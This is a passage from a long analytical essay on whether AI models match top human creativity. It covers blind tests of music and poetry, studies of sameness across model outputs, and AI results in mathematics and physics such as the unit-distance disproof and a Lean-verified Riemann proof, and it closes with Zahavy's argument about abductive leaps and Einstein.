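Music generators have done better with ordinary listeners, although the evidence dates from 2025 and concerns specialised tools. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) reports that people preferred music from the commercial generator Suno to recordings from MTG-Jamendo, a public music dataset, by a considerable margin. Matching a hit song or a great composer would be much harder. Results also vary by tool. Listeners in *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found Suno's songs considerably more human-sounding than those from another generator, Stable Audio.

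Listeners can sometimes spot Suno's songs, however. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) gave listeners pairs of songs, one by a person and one that a Suno user had generated. Listeners identified the AI song more reliably when the two songs were similar, and they relied mainly on the vocals and on technical flaws or features of the sound.

Humour is hard to study because people often disagree about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (April 2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines and agreed on fewer than a third of the pairs. *HumorRank* (April 2026) ranks nine models using AI judges, two of which, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, produced very similar rankings. But ranking models against one another cannot show whether any of them is as funny as a professional comedian. AI judges can also differ sharply from people. GPT-4o's ratings of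 Rondini and colleagues' pictures showed no significant difference overall between the human and AI ones.

### One good poem and a varied body of work

A blind test usually shows each reader only a few works, so it can miss repetition across a model's output. Suppose a magazine editor receives 100 poems about time from a model, and 80 of them compare time to a river. Any one of them might be good enough to print, but the editor would not print all 80, and a poet who kept repeating the comparison would struggle to build a career.

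In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this sameness on 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings meant to encourage variety. The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, as the Divergent Association Task does with single words, and averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of a model's 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two main groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

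These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this reference point is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

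Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs were above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 record what each of 750 newer metaphors, written by 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, compared time to. Of these, 80.5% compared it to a river and only 13.6% to a weaver, so one idea dominated instead of two. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

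People might choose the river metaphor for time just as often, since it is one of the oldest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of them. Two 2025 studies do compare models with people. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey from April 2026, cites one in which each extra essay added less variety to a collection of model-written essays than to a collection of human ones. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* describes the other, which found that models' stories repeat plot elements from one attempt to the next, while people rarely recreate one another's plots.

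Better prompts help with some of this. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the wording became much more varied, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (June 2026) found something similar with design problems. Prompting made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions as a group remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

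The models' styles do differ, however. In *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by other models. Each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models with recognisable styles can still use the same image of a river, and a style that a reader can identify from one text is itself a kind of repetition.

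Fine-tuning offers a partial solution, because 30 models trained on 30 authors should write in 30 different ways. But that variety comes from the authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues had only one passage from each model, so they could not tell whether ten stories from the same model would repeat one another. The researchers behind Naomi Efron had to choose its 18 test poems partly to avoid near-duplicates.

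A few models now write for millions of people. If those models keep producing the same ideas, running more copies of them will not add much variety. Dong and Yakura (2026) go further in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a July preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They conclude that models can neither imitate nor sustain the creativity that comes from differences between people.

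### Which standards AI has met

The table compares this evidence with three of the four standards for a match. Its judgments about the average person partly reflect how little practice most adults have in these arts.

| Art | Average person | Working professionals | Best living practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short poems | Met | Plausible, but no panel of poetry editors has confirmed it | Not shown |
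| Short prose in a known author's style | Met | Met, after fine-tuning | Not tested |
| Novels | Probably met | Not shown | Not shown |
| Songs | Met | Plausible for everyday music | Not shown |
| Humour | Unclear | Not shown | Not shown |
| Drawings from an abstract shape | Roughly met, with a person's idea | Not met by Stable Diffusion XL | Not met by Stable Diffusion XL |

These systems have not yet met the fourth standard, a whole culture, in any art. None has founded a new form or style that other artists took up, and because their outputs are so alike, producing more of them is less likely to lead to one.

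Premise 3 is therefore too strong if "match" means equalling professionals at short pieces, because ordinary fine-tuning achieved that in prose. It has not been refuted for the best living writers and artists, but mainly because hardly anyone has compared models with them.

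## New mathematics and science from general-purpose models

Mathematics is the best place to test premise 3, the claim that today's general-purpose systems lack something that scaling will not supply. A proof is either valid or not, whereas readers disagree about poems, and anyone can search the literature to see whether the result was proved before. That search matters because a model can find a published solution that its users mistake for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), the model had found existing solutions.

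A discovery also involves choosing the question, supplying the idea and checking the result, and a machine might do any one of these without the others.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, divides the work between an LLM that writes programs and an automatic scorer that tests them. People first write a program that attempts the problem but leave one function in it open. The system then repeats four steps:

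1. Take a few high-scoring versions of the function from a database and put them in a prompt.
2. Have the LLM write a new version that builds on them.
3. Run the program with the new function and score the result.
4. Discard the function if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise store it with its score.

One of its results concerns the cap set problem, which generalises the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three values. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Players can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. Mathematicians want to know the maximum for cards with more features. Eight features give 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set used to have 496.

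The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one unless it completes a set. They left the function that assigns priorities for the LLM to write, and scored each version by the number of cards kept. If every card has the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it keeps 256. The LLM wrote variations of this function, the loop built on those that scored well, and one eventually led to a collection of 512.

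AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to whole programs and uses stronger LLMs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

In both systems, people chose the question and wrote the scorer, the LLM supplied variations, and the scorer checked them. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes many of the hardest scientific problems as search and reasoning problems, and explains that protein folding suited AI because it had a vast space of possible answers, a measurable goal and plenty of data. Cap sets also have a vast space and a measurable goal, and they allow partial credit, since 500 cards are better than 499. Most unfinished proofs have no such score, so a system that searches for proofs needs another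 way to measure progress.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid and then shrinking the grid to make that distance 1. For example, 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts those 12 at distance 1, which gives nearly 6*n* pairs.

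Larger grids allow better choices of distance, and the number of pairs grows like $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no way of arranging the points can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as *n* grows.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny at ordinary sizes, because $n^{0.014}$ does not reach 5 until *n* is about 10⁵⁰.

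The model began with a familiar way of looking at Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of minus one. The model replaced them with numbers from larger systems called number fields. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

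1. Choose a number field in which $f$ complex coordinates describe each number.
2. Find many numbers in the field whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. These are the unit steps.
3. Collect the points whose coordinates are all below some fixed size. Adding a unit step to a point moves every coordinate by exactly 1, and often leads to another point in the collection.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. A single complex number is a point in the plane, so the result is a flat arrangement with many unit distances.

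Suppose this gives $N = A^f$ points, each with $B^f$ neighbours at distance 1 on average. The number of pairs is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} A^f B^f = \tfrac{1}{2} N^{1+\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

If $A$ stays the same and $B$ stays above 1 as the fields get larger, the number of points grows without limit while $\delta$ does not shrink. The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of such fields. The model used results by Golod and Shafarevich, which number theorists had developed for other purposes, to show that one exists.

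### How new was the idea?

Noga Alon and eight other mathematicians checked the proof and then commented on it individually. Alon noted that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Arul Shankar thought the model was capable of original, ingenious ideas. He pointed out that Erdős fixed the number field and used more and more primes, whereas the model fixed the primes and used larger and larger fields.

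Sawin explained why people were likely to miss this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to try another fixed field, but every fixed field gives essentially the same bound, so there is no obvious reason to expect a sequence of fields to do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered using fields of increasing size, but he found the approach daunting because it so often fails.

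Other comments were more reserved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of the original grid. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a suitable group of experts would have found the construction if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for a counterexample. But telling the experts to look for a counterexample would have given them a useful clue, since most people believed the conjecture.

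Timothy Gowers proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, an idea related to Kolmogorov complexity. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing size. He guessed that the series was fairly short, and shorter than the one needed for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof on a related problem. Even so, he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals.

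In Boden's terms, the model combined two distant subjects and explored an existing space very well, but did not transform that space. According to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan reached a similar view. He called the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, but thought it still assembled ideas from the literature.

Many earlier AI solutions were less inventive. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) found that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. There were exceptions, such as the solution to another Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Physics World reports that an LLM ignored Erdős's probabilistic framing and found a different route, which led to a proof of less than a page.

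### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Wood also warned that one success does not show how often models claim a proof that is wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts failures as well. In August 2026, Bloom selected 68 of the 652 unsolved Erdős problems, choosing those he considered significant and difficult. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

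GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents this as the first systematic comparison on a fixed list with equal budgets, after a series of isolated demonstrations. The Lean requirement probably lowered the scores. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because nobody had formalised one of the deep results it relies on.

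Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

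Problem 1 is about collections of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra disproved this.

The successful attempts were cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A further 172 attempts on other problems produced nothing. Astra could therefore solve some important open problems but was unlikely to solve any particular one.

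Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. The count includes all solutions, whether or not they used AI. It is still better evidence than most announcements, because Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which would be solved.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model.

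The October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was much larger. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure, and the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

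These numbers are not a success rate, because a group can contain several proofs of the same result. OpenAI's employees also selected the results they considered most important, according to CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026).

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many but not all of the manuscripts and acknowledged that the others might contain errors. It consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel had not endorsed the findings and that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when it was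 released.

OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, also remained provisional. In November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but that they had not fully vetted it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, have a real part of 1/2. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a related problem, but Scientific American explained that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

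Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The first news reports rightly called the proof unverified. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

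A bug in Lean could in theory cause it to accept a false proof. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The theorem is therefore about as secure as machine checking can make it. The theorem also implies one of OpenAI's October claims, that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, but it does not show that OpenAI's own argument is correct.

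People are still far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft from 22 November, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for a solution also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

The ideas came from both Alpöge and Claude, judging by Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, and Claude then went well beyond him. The proof adapts an earlier method by Stepanov that relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts,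 and made the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would take 1,000 steps.

This is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he also acknowledged that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof, so much of it probably did come from the model. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, did not think anyone had been about to find the proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but he had not finished it and mathematicians were still examining it in late November.

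It is too early to classify the proof in Boden's terms. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cites Terence Tao's prediction that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, but mathematicians will need to understand the argument before they can tell which it is.

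### Unpublished physics problems

Physics offers weaker evidence of new ideas. In a test reported in October 2026, physicists gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* gives the scores:

| Model | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
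| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. The physicists marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. The problem it missed was to find the differential equation behind a given curve, and an ambiguity in the question made the search harder.

The physicists nevertheless describe this as a test of applying known methods, not of making a fundamentally new discovery. They had chosen each problem, stated it precisely and worked out an answer to grade the models against. Researchers at the frontier also have to decide which problems matter, how to formulate them and when to change direction, and the models were worse at those tasks.

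John Sous, a physicist at Yale, makes a similar distinction in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* He expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but is less sure about research that starts with something confusing and requires a new model to explain it. His group re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had counted as wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors.

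In experimental science, it can also be unclear where an idea came from. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover an enzyme, and a group of biologists replies that it had already studied the enzyme and shared its findings with the model. Experiments could show whether the enzyme works as claimed, but not who had the idea first. If the biologists are right, people supplied at least part of the idea, and the model's credit depends on what it added to their findings.

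### Who did what

| Case | Who chose the question | Who supplied the idea | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap set | Researchers | An LLM, within a program the researchers had outlined | An automatic scorer |
| Unit distances | Erdős posed it and OpenAI selected it | OpenAI's model, using published number theory | Mathematicians |
| Epoch AI's tests | Erdős posed or studied the problems and Bloom selected them | GPT-6 Astra | Lean |
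| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI set the problems and selected the results | OpenAI's model | Lean for many, with others unconfirmed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it and Alpöge pursued it | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
| Fifty physics problems | Physicists | Known methods, which the models had to choose and apply | Physicists |

People chose the question in every case. This could be a limit of the models, but it may only reflect how companies use them. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, observed that the best autonomous results came from running models through whole lists of problems, whereas mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions. Gowers expected AI to soon become good at asking questions and building theories, but solving a problem from a list requires neither.

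Premise 3 is now false for solving stated problems in mathematics, by the standard of the best living practitioners. A model produced the unit-distance proof without human help, and leading mathematicians thought it worthy of the best journals. The Riemann proof is a greater achievement, but a mathematician contributed to it. Neither proof shows that the same models can match the best people in physics, biology or poetry.

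### Scaling, training or search

Search clearly matters. FunSearch depends on it, and a good search can compensate for a weaker model. After the unit-distance result, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Its system ran 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as the earlier result.

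Something similar happened with the sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Four mathematicians, inspired by the unit-distance construction, disproved it for the real numbers. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) then showed that a public model released before their proof could have disproved it too, when prompted for a plan, a proof and a critical review. In both experiments, however, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, so they knew the problem was worth giving to a model.

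OpenAI describes its model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added machinery for searching through proof strategies. But its written reasoning was a kind of search. Shankar noted that the model tried a vast range of ideas before it reached the crucial one and then worked out the proof methodically.

Astra also solved more problems when given more computing power at the time of use. Its successful attempts on problems 1, 548 and 571 all cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit. This is a simple form of scaling, though the 172 failures show that extra attempts often achieve nothing.

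Scaling is harder to separate from new training methods in the models themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. This progress might come from a new training method, more computing power, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which because, as Epoch AI complains, companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their best results. The strongest evidence against the second half of premise 3 therefore comes from search and spending at the time of use, which outsiders have been able to test.

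## The Einstein test and the ability said to be missing

Erdős stated the unit-distance problem in terms mathematicians already understood, 80 years before OpenAI's model solved it. Some of the greatest scientific work begins without a stated problem and produces new concepts. The strongest remaining argument for premise 3 is that today's general-purpose systems cannot do such work, however many stated problems they solve.

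### Hassabis's two tests

According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), Demis Hassabis suggested in early 2026 testing an AI system by giving it all the knowledge that existed before 1911 and seeing whether it could independently produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff is essential because any current LLM has been trained on many accounts of the theory and could repeat one.

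General relativity is a theory of gravity. Newton treated gravity as a force that acts at a distance. Einstein replaced the force with geometry, so that matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest available path. His final equations were

$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2} g_{ik} R = -\kappa T_{ik}$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Each index covers three dimensions of space and one of time, so this line stands for ten equations. A system that reached these or equivalent equations without help would pass the test.

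This is an extremely high standard. Thousands of capable physicists had access to the same knowledge in 1911 and did not find the theory. A system that failed could still be as creative as any physicist alive today, so we would learn much more from a pass than from a failure.

The date also makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, and he included the idea in a review article he was writing. Text from before 1911 therefore contains the central idea of the theory. A system would only have to develop it, though that took Einstein eight years.

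Hassabis's other demand, that a system should invent a game as deep as Go and not just a new move like Move 37, is harder to grade than rediscovering general relativity, because a new game can't be checked against a known answer that observations support. A program could generate thousands of sets of rules, train a copy of AlphaZero on each, and reject the games that the first player always wins or in which skill makes little difference. That would measure part of a game's depth. Judging its elegance would require human players, and it might take decades to learn whether people would keep playing it.

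### A gap in the record

So far, AI has produced nothing comparable to general relativity. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI examples of the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter. The third category includes calculus and general relativity, and its entry for AI is a question mark.

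They think the missing skill is asking the right questions and inventing principles to guide a new theory, and they argue that AI has been moving away from this. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit equations in data, whereas recent successes such as AlphaFold make excellent predictions without a readable theory. But Shalyt and colleagues attribute this trend to researchers' incentives and practical choices. If few people have tried to build systems that invent principles, the lack of examples is weak evidence that such systems are impossible.

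*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on automated discovery, finds a similar gap. It surveys fourteen systems, including FunSearch and AlphaFold, and finds none that takes a theory that already fits the data and returns one that fits equally well with less structure. The paper calls this reinterpretation. Special relativity is an example, because it matched the predictions of an older theory without the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The survey covers what each system was reported to do, so it does not show whether a current LLM could reinterpret a theory if asked.

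### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy (2026) proposes an explanation for the gap in *LLMs can't jump*. He is a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, so he does not doubt that machines can reason formally. He argues from the history of physics and reports no experiments.

It relies on a distinction by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided reasoning into three kinds. Peirce's own illustration was a bag of beans:

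- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans are from this bag, and they are all white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- **Abduction** goes from a rule and a result to a case that would explain it. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so they came from this bag.

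Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The white beans might have come from a different bag.

Zahavy extends abduction to cover proposing a new rule as well as proposing a case that falls under a known one, but the two are very different achievements. A doctor who infers measles from a rash is using a known rule, whereas Einstein had to propose a rule that nobody had. LLMs routinely make inferences like the doctor's when they look for the cause of a software fault.

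Even the extended definition covers things models can now do. Zahavy says the puzzles in François Chollet's ARC-AGI test require an abductive leap. Each puzzle shows two to five examples of a grid before and after a hidden rule changes it. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples, which are too few for statistics. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the test. Zahavy could reply that these puzzles leave out the physical imagination Einstein relied on. His case against LLMs would then depend on physical imagination, not on abduction in general.

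### Zahavy's argument step by step

The argument has six steps:

1. Scientific discovery is a cycle. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew a diagram in which a jump leads from sense experience up to a set of axioms. Deduction then leads from the axioms to particular statements, which scientists check against experience.
2. LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction.
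3. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there were too few observations that Newton's theory got wrong.
4. Deduction could not have produced it either, because axioms are where deduction starts.
5. Einstein therefore used abduction, and he did so by imagining physical experiences.
6. LLMs have no access to physical experience, so they cannot make the jump.

The proofs of the past year confirm the second step's claim about deduction, but the step may overstate AI's ability at induction. Zahavy himself cites a study by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict where a planet would go next. But when they adapted it to work out the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity. It had learned shortcuts that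 fitted the data, rather than the law behind the data.

This shows that accurate prediction is not proof of understanding. It is weaker evidence about whether an LLM could discover a law, since the researchers trained their model on orbits, not on physics books. Kepler also described the planets' orbits without any concept of force, which Newton later supplied.

### Were the data too scarce?

Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known faults in 1907. It requires an object's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, to equal its gravitational mass, on which gravity pulls. Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which drifted about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than the theory predicted. Astronomers suspected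 that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, caused the extra drift.

Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had nothing to work on, because the errors were already close to zero. The best evidence for general relativity, such as Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came after the theory.

But a theory can leave something unexplained without making a wrong prediction. Newton's theory gave no reason for inertial and gravitational mass to be equal, so their agreement to one part in a billion was a coincidence. Einstein called the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law", and his insight gave it a meaning. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences as well as errors would have had a very good clue.

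Such a system could also look for the shortest theory that fits the facts. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has championed the view that discovery is a form of data compression, and replacing two kinds of mass with one clearly shortens the theory. Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Einstein first spent years on wrong and complicated equations, and a machine searching for simplicity might have added Vulcan and stopped. This is a good objection to a program that accepts only immediate improvements, but it is weaker against one that explores unpromising ideas for a while, as AlphaGo's search did.

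### What Maxwell's equations supplied

The claim that Einstein had little to go on is weakest for special relativity, the 1905 theory that general relativity extends. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, give light a single speed, $c$. In Newton's mechanics, speeds add and subtract, so someone who chases a beam of light at half its speed should see it move away at only half of $c$. Physicists had good evidence for both theories, but anyone could have found by reading that the two could not both be exactly right.

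Einstein kept $c$ the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and gave up the idea that everyone shares the same time. If one observer moves at speed $v$ relative to another, their times are related by

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $t$ and $x$ are the time and position of an event for one observer, and $t'$ is its time for the other. At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a moving clock advances 8 seconds for every 10 seconds on clocks at rest.

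Even Einstein's thought experiment about this theory depended on Maxwell's equations. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes how he imagined catching up with a beam of light and seeing it hang motionless beside him. He rejected the picture partly because the equations did not allow a stationary light wave. So he was testing an image against a theory he had read, rather than going from raw experience to axioms.

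Zahavy accepts much of this. He thinks an AI could detect the conflict as it detects a bug in a program, and he even counts the idea of a field theory of gravity, modelled on Maxwell's, as a deduction. But he maintains that choosing which assumption to give up is a separate ability. The history gives his view some support. Henri Poincaré had the quantity $t'$ before Einstein but regarded it as "fictitious time". With the same mathematics available, Einstein drew the radical conclusion that $t'$ was time itself.

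Much of the later work on general relativity was also search and error-correction. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right measure of curvature and came close to the final equations. They dropped these equations because a wrong assumption about what a weak, unchanging gravitational field looks like led them to believe that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake delayed them by two years, and Einstein published the correct equations in November 1915, in the last of four papers in four weeks. Zahavy thinks that a modern LLM with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived the theory and might have caught the mistake. This leaves only a few assumptions for the jump to explain. The main one is the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which a model trained up to Hassabis's cutoff would already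 have been given.

### Does the jump need a body?

Einstein called the equivalence principle the happiest thought of his life. He realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. In another version of this thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed box while a rocket accelerates it through empty space. When she lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Zahavy believes Einstein reached the principle by simulating these sensations, and he quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

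Einstein may have thought this way, but that doesn't mean a machine has to. The box can be described in algebra. If its acceleration is $a$, the floor gains $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ on a released ball in $t$ seconds. On Earth, where falling objects accelerate at $g$, the ball drops $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. Neither formula contains the ball's mass, and they are identical when $a = g$. A system with no body can work this out. The hard part was suspecting that the match was a fundamental fact about gravity. Every other physicist had felt a fall too, so bodily experience was not enough.

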